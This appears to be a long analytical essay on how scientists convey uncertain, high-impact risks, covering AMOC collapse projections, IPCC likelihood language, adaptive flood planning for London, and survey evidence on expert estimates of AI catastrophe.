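Most climate model runs stop in 2100, but in 2025 Drijfhout and colleagues examined runs that continue further, some to 2300 or 2500. By Keating's account, the AMOC shut down after 2100 in 67% of runs with very high emissions, 30% with medium emissions and 25% with low emissions. The figures on climatetippingpoints.info are 70%, 37% and 25%. According to the site, the researchers inferred these shares partly by extrapolating declines that were still under way. In most models where the AMOC had weakened by half in 2100, it eventually shut down. The early sign in the models was a loss of deep mixing in the North Atlantic around the middle of this century.

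A second 2025 study, which shares an author with the first, examined when decline becomes self-sustaining, using an indicator based on how much water sinks in the north. Keating reports that under medium emissions, the collapse could begin as early as 2063.

In April 2026 Portmann and colleagues used ocean observations to narrow projections of AMOC weakening. Their approach relies on a relationship across models between features of today's ocean, such as temperature and salinity, and how far the AMOC weakens later. They tried several statistical methods and chose the one that best predicted each model's result from those of the others. Under medium emissions, the projected weakening by 2100 changed from 32 ± 37% to 51 ± 8%. ICCI's *AMOC May Weaken by Around 50% This Century with Even “Moderate” Emissions* (2026) attributes the stronger decline partly to correcting the models' errors in South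 Atlantic salinity.

### Studies that find the circulation resilient

Another 2025 study, *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes*, subjected 34 models to much harsher conditions than anyone expects. Some experiments abruptly quadrupled carbon dioxide and held it there for 150 years, and others added large amounts of fresh water to the North Atlantic. The AMOC weakened but did not collapse. Winds over the Southern Ocean sustained some of the circulation by pulling deep water to the surface. The study concludes that a collapse this century, meaning a fall below 6 sverdrups, is unlikely.

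Caltech's *Atlantic Ocean Current Expected to Undergo Limited Weakening with Climate Change* describes work by Bonan and colleagues, who also used observations to correct the models. Their method relied on the physical relationship between the AMOC's depth and the density of the water. They projected a weakening of 18 to 43% by 2100, even with very high emissions, while Portmann and colleagues projected 43 to 59% with medium emissions. The two ranges meet only at 43%, so Portmann and colleagues' ± 8% reflects the error within one method, and the choice of method adds considerably more uncertainty.

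Most models omit meltwater from Greenland, so critics have suspected that they make the AMOC look too stable. *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* tested this by running one model four times with the meltwater and four times without, under very high emissions until 2300. The meltwater reached 0.09 sverdrups by 2100 and more than 0.3 by 2300. It weakened the AMOC further but had little effect on how abrupt or reversible the change was. *Reversible Atlantic overturning despite continued Greenland ice sheet melt* also found that the circulation could recover. These results weaken one important argument for expecting an earlier or more permanent collapse than the models show.

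Direct measurements of the AMOC, taken by moored instruments at 26.5°N since 2004, are inconclusive. The flow averaged 18 to 19 sverdrups in 2004–08 and 15 to 17 in 2011–20, but Keating cites research suggesting that scientists cannot separate human influence from natural swings until at least 2033. *A pause in the weakening of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* reports that the decline stopped in the early 2010s. ICCI's *Increasing Evidence of AMOC Weakening Across the North Atlantic* (2026) describes a continuing decline along the ocean's western edge and strengthening along its eastern edge.

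For earlier periods, scientists rely on indirect evidence such as sediments and sea temperatures. *Can we trust projections of AMOC weakening based on climate models* (McCarthy and Caesar, 2023) found that models and observations often disagreed about whether the AMOC strengthened or weakened during the 20th century. The most contentious question at the 2026 workshop was whether the AMOC has weakened since 1850.

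### Did AR6's wording hold up?

Taken literally, the first statement has held up. Even the more alarming projections mostly show the AMOC at about half strength in 2100, and the 34-model study directly supports the IPCC.

The IPCC's statement still gave false comfort because it stopped at 2100. Van Westen told Keating that in some simulations the AMOC is still at 12 sverdrups in 2100 but is already collapsing. If that is right, the AMOC could pass the point of no return within the lifetimes of people alive today, and the IPCC's statement would still be true. Governments need to know when a collapse could become unavoidable, but AR6's summary covered only when it would be complete. Drijfhout and colleagues argued that shutdown rates like theirs no longer fit the label "low-likelihood". Keating fairly replies that AR6 covered this century and they were discussing later ones, but a reader of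 the summary could easily have missed the distinction.

The conditional statement has held up better. *Nordic report highlights risks linked to AMOC tipping* (2026), from the Swedish weather service SMHI, lists the effects described as robust in a recent review: cooling around the North Atlantic, higher seas in northern Europe and changes in tropical rainfall. The size of the cooling in winter and summer is less certain, and the effects on food and energy are poorly understood.

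Researchers have since estimated some of the consequences. In a 2025 study that Keating describes, a collapse under medium emissions brought cold extremes close to −20°C in London and −48°C in Oslo. A 2020 study found that arable farming could largely cease in the United Kingdom. These estimates depend on particular models, but they are far more useful to a planner than "abrupt shifts in regional weather patterns".

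Participants in the 2025 workshop on high-impact events recommended that AR7 do more of this, according to WCRP and IPCC. They advised comparing worlds with and without an AMOC collapse and including such what-if scenarios in the IPCC's online atlas. They also recommended assessing how much each avoided fraction of a degree lowers the chance of tipping, which would let the third statement give the size of the effect as well as its direction.

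### Temperatures and probabilities

The usual estimate of the AMOC's threshold is 4°C of global warming, with a range of 1.4 to 8°C. The bottom of that range is close to today's warming, and the top is far above AR6's best estimate for 2100 under very high emissions, so the estimate adds little to the statement that the risk rises with warming. The 2025 study of sinking water proposed lowering the estimate to about 2.5°C. Van Westen and colleagues doubt that a single temperature threshold is very meaningful, because the threshold in their model depended on how fast the world warmed.

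Researchers can estimate a probability directly by running a model many times under the same emissions and counting the collapses. *Constructing efficient score functions for rare event simulation in high-dimensional ocean-climate models* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Romanou and colleagues in which the AMOC collapsed in two of ten runs under moderate emissions. That suggests a 20% chance of collapse, but with only ten runs, the usual 95% interval is about 3% to 56%. The interval also covers only random variation between runs of that model, and a different model might show no collapses at all.

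The public heard a higher figure. *Atlantic current system AMOC now looks far more likely to collapse* quotes Stefan Rahmstorf, an oceanographer at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, who recalled that experts once put the chance of a shutdown at "maybe 5%" and added, "Now it looks like it's more than 50%." According to climatetippingpoints.info, arriving at such a number requires treating the share of models in which the AMOC shuts down as a real-world probability and assuming emissions between the medium and very high scenarios.

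If those two scenarios get equal weight, the chance of a shutdown is about 54% with climatetippingpoints.info's shares and 49% with Keating's. But Van Vuuren and colleagues now consider the very high scenario implausible. Without it, the chance falls to 37% and 30% respectively. It could still be higher if real oceans are less stable than modelled ones, as some researchers suspect. These estimates cover shutdowns at any time, mostly after 2100. Rahmstorf's judgement may be reasonable, but nobody can assess it without knowing the period and the emissions he had in mind.

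Some news outlets confused his estimate with the projection by Portmann and colleagues, which was a similar number. According to climatetippingpoints.info, Channel 4 News reported that scientists put the chance of a catastrophic slowdown by 2100 at over 50%. The Portmann study had found that the AMOC would probably weaken by about 50%, and it did not calculate a probability of collapse.

### The limits of early-warning statistics

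Even if nobody can give the odds in advance, the AMOC's own fluctuations might show that a threshold is close. In the simple model above, the flow returns to normal after a small disturbance at a rate of 2q − 1. This rate falls from 1 with no fresh water input to 0.45 at an input of 0.20 and zero at the threshold. As recovery slows, successive measurements become more alike, and the fluctuations grow because new disturbances arrive before earlier ones have faded. Statisticians look for both signs in long records.

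A 2021 study found early warning signs of a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation in eight records of temperature and salinity. A 2023 study used sea surface temperatures to predict that the collapse would occur between 2037 and 2109.

This prediction depends on assumptions that may not hold. *Constructing efficient score functions for rare event simulation in high-dimensional ocean-climate models* notes that the method assumes a slow approach to a threshold. The AMOC might instead collapse because of a chance fluctuation or, as van Westen and colleagues found, because the climate changed too quickly. Direct measurements also cover only about 20 years, so researchers use sea temperatures as a substitute, and the workshop's participants disagreed about how well these track the AMOC.

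MacGilchrist and colleagues report broad agreement that such statistics are "not yet fit for purpose" in the real world, with false alarms a significant concern. Niklas Boers, who works with Rahmstorf in Potsdam, told Keating that the AMOC has lost stability but that the method cannot predict when it might tip. If a record is too short to confirm that a threshold is approaching, it is also too short to rule that out.

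Physical indicators look more promising. One is the amount of fresh water the AMOC carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic, and another is the path of the Gulf Stream. Each corresponds to a process that oceanographers understand and can measure, unlike a general rise in variability. But the indicators' critical values still come from models.

### What governments have done

In 2024, Rahmstorf handed Iceland's environment minister a letter from 44 climate scientists urging the Nordic countries to support research and act to prevent an AMOC collapse, according to JPI Oceans' *AMOC at the crossroads, Arctic Circle Assembly 2025* (2025). The Nordic Council of Ministers sponsored a workshop in October 2025, which led to a report the following February. The report called for deep emissions cuts, long-term funding for ocean measurements and an early warning system that combines observations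 with models.

Two of the institutions that publicised the Nordic report on AMOC tipping described the danger differently. SMHI calls it "a serious possibility" that the AMOC could pass a tipping point before 2100 and almost completely collapse in the following century. Arctic Centre's *Nordic report on the impacts of a AMOC tipping urges stronger mitigation* (2026) describes a shutdown as unlikely but possible at relatively low levels of warming. Both made the same recommendations, which suggests the advice did not depend much on the odds.

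Iceland went furthest, designating a potential AMOC collapse as a national security concern, as its climate minister told Reuters in November 2025. Two European research bodies had begun a joint assessment of the AMOC in early 2025 (JPI Climate, 2025). The British government funds research into forecasting tipping points through its Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which supported the 2026 workshop. But when a member of parliament asked about the AMOC in 2024, a minister replied that the government had "not assessed the effect" of a slowdown or collapse and was monitoring the research.

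Most of these measures are cheap, and a government can justify better monitoring at either a 5% or a 50% chance of collapse. The British reply is harder to defend, because AR6 had already described several consequences of a collapse without giving its probability. The government could have begun working out what those consequences would mean for the country.

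## How planners and readers respond to a warning without a probability

Reports include some outcomes because they are so serious, even though they are too uncertain to be given a probability. Coastal planners have developed methods for deciding what to do about such outcomes. Most other people have only the wording of the warning to go on, and experiments show that they often interpret it differently from the scientists who chose it.

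### Choosing a plan that works in many futures

Planners usually forecast the most likely future and pick the best measure for it. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* reports critics' objections that this approach tempts advisers to appear more certain than they are and turns disputes about policy into disputes about the forecast.

Robust decision making starts with a proposed plan. Analysts use computer simulations to test it in a wide range of possible futures and look for the conditions in which it fails. They then change the plan to deal with those conditions and test it again. The goal is a plan that works acceptably well in most futures, even if it isn't the best plan in any of them.

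The table uses invented figures to compare three ways to protect a town from the sea. Each figure is the combined cost of construction and flood damage, in millions of pounds. The last column shows what analysts call a plan's largest regret, which is the most its cost can exceed that of the best plan for the same future.

| Plan | Sea rises 0.5 m | Sea rises 1 m | Sea rises 2 m | Largest regret |
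|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 1 | 6 | 20 | 12 |
| High wall | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Low wall on foundations that can carry a higher one | 2 | 5 | 10 | 2 |

The third plan never costs more than £2 million above the best choice, so a cautious town could adopt it without estimating any probabilities. But if the sea could rise only by 0.5 m or by 2 m, the plain low wall would be cheaper on average as long as the chance of 2 m was below 1 in 11, or about 9%. A town with good reason to think the chance was far below 9% should build the plain low wall. The town only has to judge whether the chance of a 2 m rise is above or below 9%, which is easier than estimating the chance itself.

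The US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states used robust decision making to find strategies for the Colorado River basin, and Costa Rica used it to evaluate its pledge under the Paris climate agreement. The method appeals partly because people who disagree about the science can still agree on what to do. But the result depends on which futures the analysts include. An extreme future with little evidence behind it can distort a comparison of regrets, just as it can widen a probability box.

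### London's flood defences

An adaptation pathway extends this approach over time. Planners carry out the measures they need soon, identify later options, and decide in advance what change in conditions would trigger each of those options.

London's Thames Barrier, which opened in 1984, is a row of movable gates that close when a North Sea storm threatens to push too much water up the river. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, began planning for the barrier's future in 2002 and published the final Thames Estuary 2100 plan in 2012. A ten-year review, summarised in the agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, found that the plan benefits 1.42 million people and £321 billion of residential property.

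The first measures were to maintain and improve the existing walls and embankments. Planners call this work "low-regret" because it reduces flooding at a reasonable cost under a wide range of sea levels and leaves the later options open. London Climate Change Partnership's *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) lists the triggers for most of the later measures. The deadlines below come from the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*. An "extreme tide" in the table is a water level with a 0.1% chance of occurring in any one year, measured in metres above the zero point of British maps.

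| Measure | Trigger | Current deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier by 0.3 to 0.6 m | Extreme tide at Southend exceeds 5.24 m | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream by 0.5 m | Barrier closes 50 times a year on average | 2050 |
| Upgrade or replace the barrier; raise downstream defences by another 1 to 1.5 m | Extreme tide at the barrier exceeds 6.5 m | 2070 |
| Raise upstream defences by another 0.5 m | Barrier again closes 50 times a year | 2090 |
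| Add locks and a second set of gates | Still higher upstream walls would change the riverside too much | 2120 |

The limit of 50 closures protects the barrier by leaving enough time for maintenance. Higher walls upstream allow the agency to close the gates on fewer tides.

The triggers use probability where the data support it. Engineers can estimate the height of a tide with a 0.1% annual chance from past records and storm models. The pathway doesn't need a probability for long-term sea level rise, which will make such tides higher. If the sea rises faster than expected, the deadlines come sooner but the required heights stay the same. The agency checks its indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten.

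A measure has to be complete before the water reaches its threshold, so

latest date to decide = expected date of the threshold − time needed to design and build.

The agency expects to need the upgraded or new barrier by 2070 and will choose among seven options by 2040, which leaves 30 years for the work. If faster sea-level rise meant the barrier was needed by 2060, the agency would have to choose by 2030. If it was needed by 2050, the deadline for choosing would already have passed. Adaptation pathways therefore suit dangers that give enough warning to complete the response. Ice sheets may not give that much warning, because Antarctica's early ice loss may be a poor guide to its later loss.

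AR6's low-confidence tier did not exist when the agency wrote the plan, so the planners made an equivalent for their stress test. Their central case was a rise of 0.9 m in extreme water levels by 2100. They added a highly unlikely but possible scenario, called H++, partly to cover ice loss that climate models left out. H++ started at 4.2 m, according to van de Wal and colleagues. New research lowered it to 2.7 m in 2009, of which 2 m was the rise in average sea level. That 2 m falls between the 83rd and 95th percentiles of AR6's later low-confidence projections for global sea level under very high emissions.

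The planners used H++ to find out which decisions would change if it came true, rather than designing London's defences for it. The scenario changed the ranking of the long-term options but not the work for the next few decades. Improvements to the existing barrier could cope with a rise of about 2.3 m, but 4.2 m would have required a barrage, a permanently closed barrier that shuts out the tide. After the revision, a barrage was unlikely to be needed this century, according to PreventionWeb. Using H++ as a stress test therefore kept London from preparing for an expensive measure too soon and showed where the plan might fail.

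To keep its options open, the agency also intends to secure land for a new barrier at two sites downstream, though it may use only one or neither. *Adaptation thresholds and pathways for tidal flood risk management in London* extends the analysis to 2300 and identifies two further thresholds. At the first, London would need pumps as well as a movable barrier to drain the river. At the second, the barrier would have to stay closed while pumps removed the river's entire flow.

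London is a favourable case because its defences were already strong, the hazard grows slowly, and the agency could spend about £16 million on planning alone. Van de Wal and colleagues report that most people who plan for sea-level rise find high-end estimates difficult to use, if they use them at all. Those who do use them have had to become experts in the science, often with little funding, and risk a "whiplash effect" when a new study overturns the estimate they have just adopted.

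### When a range is enough

London can postpone its largest decision until 2040. A planner who has to accept or reject a measure now can use a simple calculation to check whether a more precise probability would change the choice.

Suppose a disaster has a probability p and would cause a loss L, so the expected loss is pL. A measure that costs c and cuts the probability by a fraction r reduces the expected loss by rpL. It pays if this saving is larger than its cost:

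rpL > c, or p > c ÷ (rL).

If a measure costs 10 and halves the probability of a loss of 1,000, it is worth taking when that probability is above 10 ÷ (0.5 × 1,000), or 2%. An expert range of 3 to 40% would justify the measure, even though the ends of the range differ by a factor of 13, because the whole range is above 2%. A range of 0.1 to 1% would justify rejecting it.

A range of 1 to 5% does not settle whether to buy the measure. It costs 10 and saves, on average, 5 at a probability of 1% and 25 at 5%, so the result ranges from a net loss of 5 to a net gain of 15. A planner who wanted to limit regret would buy it, since wrongly refusing could cost three times as much as wrongly buying. A planner who thought 1% much more plausible than 5% would refuse. Redesigning the measure might also settle the choice. If a version that worked as well cost 2, it would be worth buying at any probability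 above 0.4%, which is below the whole range.

Under very high emissions, estimates of the chance that sea level will rise by more than a metre by 2100 range from 2 to 51%. This range is a problem only for measures that become worth taking at a probability within it.

To use the rule, planners must know L and r, but for a disaster without precedent they may know as little about r as about p. If the measure in the example cut the probability by a tenth instead of a half, the threshold would rise from 2% to 10%. The rule also treats a loss of 1,000 as a thousand times as bad as a loss of 1. People who buy insurance treat it as worse than that, so they would usually act at a lower probability. Finally, the rule shows whether a measure is worth its cost, but planners still need the probabilities to choose among several worthwhile measures.

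### Whether experts should withhold a number

The break-even rule supports the argument that assessors should not withhold probabilities, because every choice implies one. A government that understands the costs and refuses the measure in the example is acting as if the chance of disaster were below 2%, and if no figure is published, it will still use its own.

When a warning comes without a probability, planners tend to make their own judgment of how likely the event is. The British government's risk register uses a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which excludes events so improbable that preparing for them would take a disproportionate share of resources. After the Mississippi flood of 1927, the US Army Corps of Engineers designed for the "maximum probable flood" instead of a larger "maximum possible flood". Van de Wal and colleagues recommend both approaches as examples of good practice.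 Neither term states a number, but to apply either one, officials had to judge which events were too improbable to plan for.

Those who would withhold a number can reply that a choice implies only a range of probabilities. A planner who refuses the measure implies only that the chance is below 2%, and people can agree on that while disagreeing about whether it is 1% or one in a million. This reply works when the whole range of estimates lies on one side of the threshold, but it fails when the range crosses the threshold or when planners must choose among several measures with the same money.

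A number might also keep the debate better informed. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* warns that an expert assessment can be so hesitant that overstated claims from others displace it. Although people can repeat a published number without its caveats, withholding the number doesn't prevent mistakes either, as the confused news reports about the Atlantic circulation showed.

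Another reason to withhold a probability is that a precise figure suggests knowledge nobody has. Kopp and colleagues relate this to ambiguity, a concept Daniel Ellsberg introduced into decision theory. If one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions, many people prefer to bet on the first urn, whether the prize is for drawing red or for drawing black. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn can explain both preferences, because the first implies a probability below 50% and the second implies one above 50%. A report that gave 50% for both urns would hide a difference that these people care about.

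Some supporters of numerical probabilities think it is a mistake to prefer a range to a single number. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* that a range of probabilities can always be condensed into a single, clearer estimate. Their main case is the 2011 debate among American intelligence analysts over whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Estimates ran from 30 or 40% up to 95%, and President Obama found the discussion confusing and even misleading.

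For a single decision that cannot wait, the arithmetic supports Friedman and Zeckhauser. Someone who gives equal weight to chances of 1% and 5% should act as if the chance were 3%, because the expected saving, rpL, is proportional to the probability p. The spread still matters in deciding whether to wait for more evidence, since research might move the estimate to 1% or 5%. Choosing the weights is difficult because experts who disagree about ice cliffs also disagree about how much weight the ice-cliff model deserves.

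In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser used survey experiments with national security professionals to test the common worry that precise probabilities bias decision makers. Their results went against that worry. This is useful evidence, but the questions were about security, where people are used to weighing analysts' estimates.

In 2009, the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman raised a more fundamental difficulty for cost-benefit analysis. The expected loss from climate change may depend mostly on outcomes so extreme that nobody can estimate their probability. The invented figures below illustrate this with two cases, one in which each tenfold increase in loss is five times less likely than the one before, and one in which it is twenty times less likely.

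| Loss | Chance, falling fivefold | Chance × loss | Chance, falling twentyfold | Chance × loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1 | 10% | 1 |
| 100 | 2% | 2 | 0.5% | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 4 | 0.025% | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 0.08% | 8 | 0.00125% | 0.125 |
| 100,000 | 0.016% | 16 | 0.0000625% | 0.0625 |
| Total | | 31 | | 1.94 |

If the chances fall twentyfold with each tenfold rise in loss, an analyst can stop at a loss of 1,000 and miss only a tenth of the total expected loss. If they fall fivefold, stopping there misses more than three quarters of it, and adding another row to the end of the table would add 32, more than all the previous rows together. The total depends on where the analyst stops, and no record is long enough to show which set of chances is right.

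Weitzman proved that, under his assumptions, the expected loss from warming has no upper limit, and neither does the amount society should pay to avoid it. This is because a limited set of observations can't establish how quickly the probability of warming falls as the warming gets more extreme, and because each remaining pound matters more to people as they get poorer. An analyst can get a finite answer by capping the possible loss, but the answer then depends on the cap.

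William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, replied that the result holds only under special assumptions about the extreme probabilities and about how people value near-total loss. An analyst can also publish several ceilings and show how the answer changes. If a measure's benefits exceed its costs at every reasonable ceiling, the dispute does not affect the decision.

Weitzman's argument is more a reason to doubt a single expected loss than a reason to avoid stating probabilities, and he offered rough probabilities of extreme warming himself. But it does show that the break-even rule stops being useful when the possible loss is very large. If the loss in the earlier example were 100,000 instead of 1,000, the threshold would fall from 2% to 0.02%, and experts might not be able to agree whether the chance of the disaster was above or below it.

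If experts can defend a range, they should usually publish it with the reasons for its two ends. A range gives planners something to compare with a threshold without hiding the disagreement. A single figure also helps when people have to rank measures, if the weights behind it are public. If no defensible range exists, experts can still help by describing consequences and testing plans against them, but they should expect readers to supply their own probabilities.

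### How people interpret the IPCC's words

Even when the IPCC does state a likelihood, many readers misunderstand it. Budescu, Por and Broomell, in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, gave sentences from IPCC reports to 25 groups of people in 24 countries, using 17 languages. In one sentence, the IPCC called more frequent heat waves and heavy rain "very likely", a term it defines as a probability of at least 90%. Fordham University reports that the vast majority took it to mean around 70%. Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) gives an average of 62% for the same term. People also took words for low probabilities to mean higher probabilities than the IPCC intended.

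Printing the numerical range beside the words helped. According to Fordham University, it doubled the rate of correct interpretations for the most extreme terms. Budescu (2016) proposed that the IPCC adopt this format and let authors narrow the range if their evidence allowed, as in "Likely (65%–75%)".

Another remedy is to redefine the words to match how people already use them. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built such a vocabulary from survey responses. Chicago Policy Review's *Understanding Uncertainty* reports that this vocabulary made interpretations of climate statements 63% more consistent in the United Kingdom and 100% more consistent in Australia. They also studied intelligence analysis, so the problem is not limited to climate science. But neither remedy can help with an outcome that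 has no probability range.

IPCC authors do not use the IPCC's likelihood scale consistently. In *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022) asked scientists contributing to the AR6-cycle reports which range of probabilities best matched each of four phrases. They then checked whether the answers fell within the range in the IPCC's guidance.

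| Phrase | Answers within the IPCC's range |
|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 20% |

Many of the 346 people who opened the survey skipped questions, and those who answered may not be typical of IPCC authors. Still, at best half their answers matched the guidance, even though the scientists who write the reports should be better at this task than the public.

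The survey also provides some evidence on whether people confuse confidence with probability. The authors surveyed gave estimates closer to 50% when "medium confidence" replaced "high confidence", so they did not keep the two scales separate. But they did not treat lower confidence as lower probability, and when they had less confidence that something was very unlikely, they gave it a higher chance. This is reasonable, because someone who doubts an estimate of 0 to 10% should allow for a higher figure.

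Kause and colleagues tested neither "low confidence" nor a confidence level without a likelihood term. AR6's upper tier for sea level has low confidence and no likelihood term, so their results don't show whether readers would dismiss it as improbable. Duke (2023) warns in *Probability and confidence* that people who receive intelligence reports may misunderstand how the two scales are related.

### "Unlikely", "a small possibility" and "cannot be ruled out"

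Whether a phrase is negative or positive can matter even when both versions convey nearly the same probability. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues ran eight preregistered experiments with 4,150 participants in total. In the second, they randomly assigned 481 British residents to read climate forecasts that used either "unlikely" or "there is a small possibility".

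| | "Unlikely" | "A small possibility" |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability readers inferred | 24% | 19% |
| Chose a reason why the event would not happen | 97% | 20% |
| Thought the scientist disagreed with colleagues | 48% | 22% |
| Applied the phrase to a value that no model had produced | 60% | 11% |

Readers gave "unlikely" a slightly higher probability, but the word drew their attention to reasons the event would not happen. Most also thought it described values beyond anything the models had projected. Misunderstanding the graph does not explain this, since 86% answered every question about it correctly and they interpreted the word this way as often as the rest.

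A third experiment put the phrases in newspaper headlines and asked 414 people how many climate scientists out of 100 would agree. For a forecast of rising temperatures in Australia, people inferred much more agreement from "a small possibility" than from "unlikely". The effect size, which is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers, was 1.17, and researchers usually regard 0.8 as large. For a forecast of less rain in Africa, it was only 0.21.

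The effect on concern is less clear. In a fifth experiment, 802 people read a forecast of 3°C of warming attributed to the IPCC. They inferred more agreement from "a small probability" or "10–33%" than from "unlikely", but the wording did not change how worried they were. In a sixth experiment, with 873 people, positive wording did raise concern about a temperature forecast. Juanchich and colleagues also cite a computer game in which players were less likely to evacuate if they read that a landslide was "unlikely" than if they read that it had "a small probability".

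These results are evidence against using the name "low-likelihood, high-impact outcome". In the first experiment, which had 301 participants, 86% of those who read "the likelihood is low" chose a reason why the event would not happen. If the name has the same effect, it undermines the purpose of reporting such outcomes. "High impact potential event", the name proposed at the 2025 workshop, avoids the problem by not mentioning likelihood.

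These experiments did not test "cannot be ruled out", the wording in AR6's summary. The phrase contains two negatives, but a reader completing the sentence "A collapse cannot be ruled out, because…" would probably give a reason why the collapse might happen. If so, the phrase should direct attention to the chance of collapse, as "a small possibility" does. It may be worse at conveying how large that chance is, because it could describe a chance of one in a million or one of 40%.

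Karl Halvor Teigen and Petra Filkuková found that people use "can" to describe the most extreme outcomes, yet believe those outcomes are fairly probable. The sentence "sea level can rise by 2 m" may therefore alarm people more than its author intends, while "a rise of 2 m is unlikely" may lead them to dismiss the possibility. An author can reduce both risks by giving a probability range or, if there isn't one, by explaining what would have to happen before the outcome could occur.

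### Worst cases and trust

Scientists sometimes worry that admitting uncertainty will reduce the public's trust in them. Lauren Howe, Jon Krosnick and colleagues tested this in *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions* (2019), with a nationally representative sample of 1,174 American adults. All of them read that scientists expected the sea to rise by about 4 feet in the next 100 years. Some also read a worst case of 7 feet, and others read both the worst case and a best case of 1 foot.

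In *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm*, De Witte (2019) reports that giving both the best and worst cases raised the share of people with high trust in scientists by 7.9 percentage points, compared with giving only the most likely figure. Giving the worst case alone did not have this effect. Half the participants then read an extra sentence saying that storm surges could make the effects worse in unpredictable ways. Among them, the share with high trust was 4.9 points lower than among people who had read only the most likely figure. The results were similar across education levels and political parties.

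AR6's summary figure for sea level resembles the less successful messages. Its dashed line shows a high outcome with no matching low one, and the text attributes it to deep uncertainty. The IPCC could add the bottom of the low-confidence range, 0.6 m, which it published elsewhere in the assessment. It should still report the part it cannot quantify, even if that loses some trust, because planners who never hear about ice-sheet collapse can't prepare for it. Howe and colleagues' extra sentence was also very vague. Explaining how an ice sheet could collapse, and where to look for the first signs, might reduce trust less, but their experiment did not test such an explanation.

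Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues (2019), in *Climate scientists’ wide prediction intervals may be more likely*, found that people perceive wide ranges as less certain. But if two ranges come from the same projection and one contains the other, the wider one is at least as likely to include the true value. AR6's sea-level range of 0.5 to 2.3 m is cautious, but readers may take its width as a sign that the scientists know very little.

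These results on trust and negative wording all come from statements about climate, and may not apply to a danger that people know less about or that their political leaders discuss differently. Evidence from other subjects is limited. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* reported experiments in the United Kingdom in which people's prior attitudes did not change how they responded to uncertainty, even on contested subjects such as immigration. But those experiments were about measured facts, and people may find uncertainty about the future harder to accept.

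Numbers can also affect how people judge a forecaster afterwards. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) reports two experiments comparing verbal and numerical forecasts. When forecasters had given an event a low probability, those who used numbers were judged more credible than those who used words if the event happened, but less credible if it did not. In most years, a forecaster who gives a number for a rare disaster will therefore probably look slightly worse than one who uses words, but will look better in the year the disaster occurs.

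## How the chance of AI catastrophe is presented now

Experts and forecasters publish numerical probabilities of AI catastrophe, while the main international assessments describe it in words without estimating its probability. A few writers have published fictional accounts of it with dated events. People quote the numbers most, but researchers disagree about whether governments should use them at all.

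### A panel of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see each other's anonymous answers between rounds. The study recruited 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

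The study covered 24 risks, from discrimination to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. For each risk within their expertise, panellists divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once for "business as usual", in which governments and companies take no new measures against AI risks, and once for a scenario in which new "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures are taken.

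Under business as usual, the panel's average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic measures, five risks stayed above 10%, and all 24 stayed at 5% or more. The table gives some of the highest figures, with 95% intervals where the paper's main text gives them.

| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
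| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| AI systems with goals that conflict with people's | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |

These figures depend heavily on the definition of a catastrophe. The study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage on a civilisational scale to things such as democracy or privacy. A cyberattack that killed nobody could count. Treating $100 billion as equivalent to a million deaths values each death at $100,000, while American regulators use a figure in the millions. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent and that panellists may have imagined different ways of reaching them. The panel gave false information a 12.8% chance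 of catastrophic harm, which probably reflects fears for democracy more than fears of mass death. So the study does not give the chance of AI causing millions of deaths or worse.

Saeri and colleagues do not give an overall chance of catastrophe, even by their own definition. They did not ask for the probability that at least one of the risks would lead to catastrophe, and they warn that the outcomes are likely to be correlated. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If the catastrophes always occurred together, it would be 10%.

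The intervals in the table are also easy to misread, because they show how precisely the study measured the panel's average, not how much the panellists disagreed. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, so a probability box containing every panellist's answer would be much wider than 17 to 26%.

The panel may also have been more worried than AI experts in general. Some members nominated themselves, and all rated only the risks they specialised in. Saeri and colleagues point out both problems and add that knowing a subject well does not make someone good at forecasting it.

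### Surveys and forecasting tournaments

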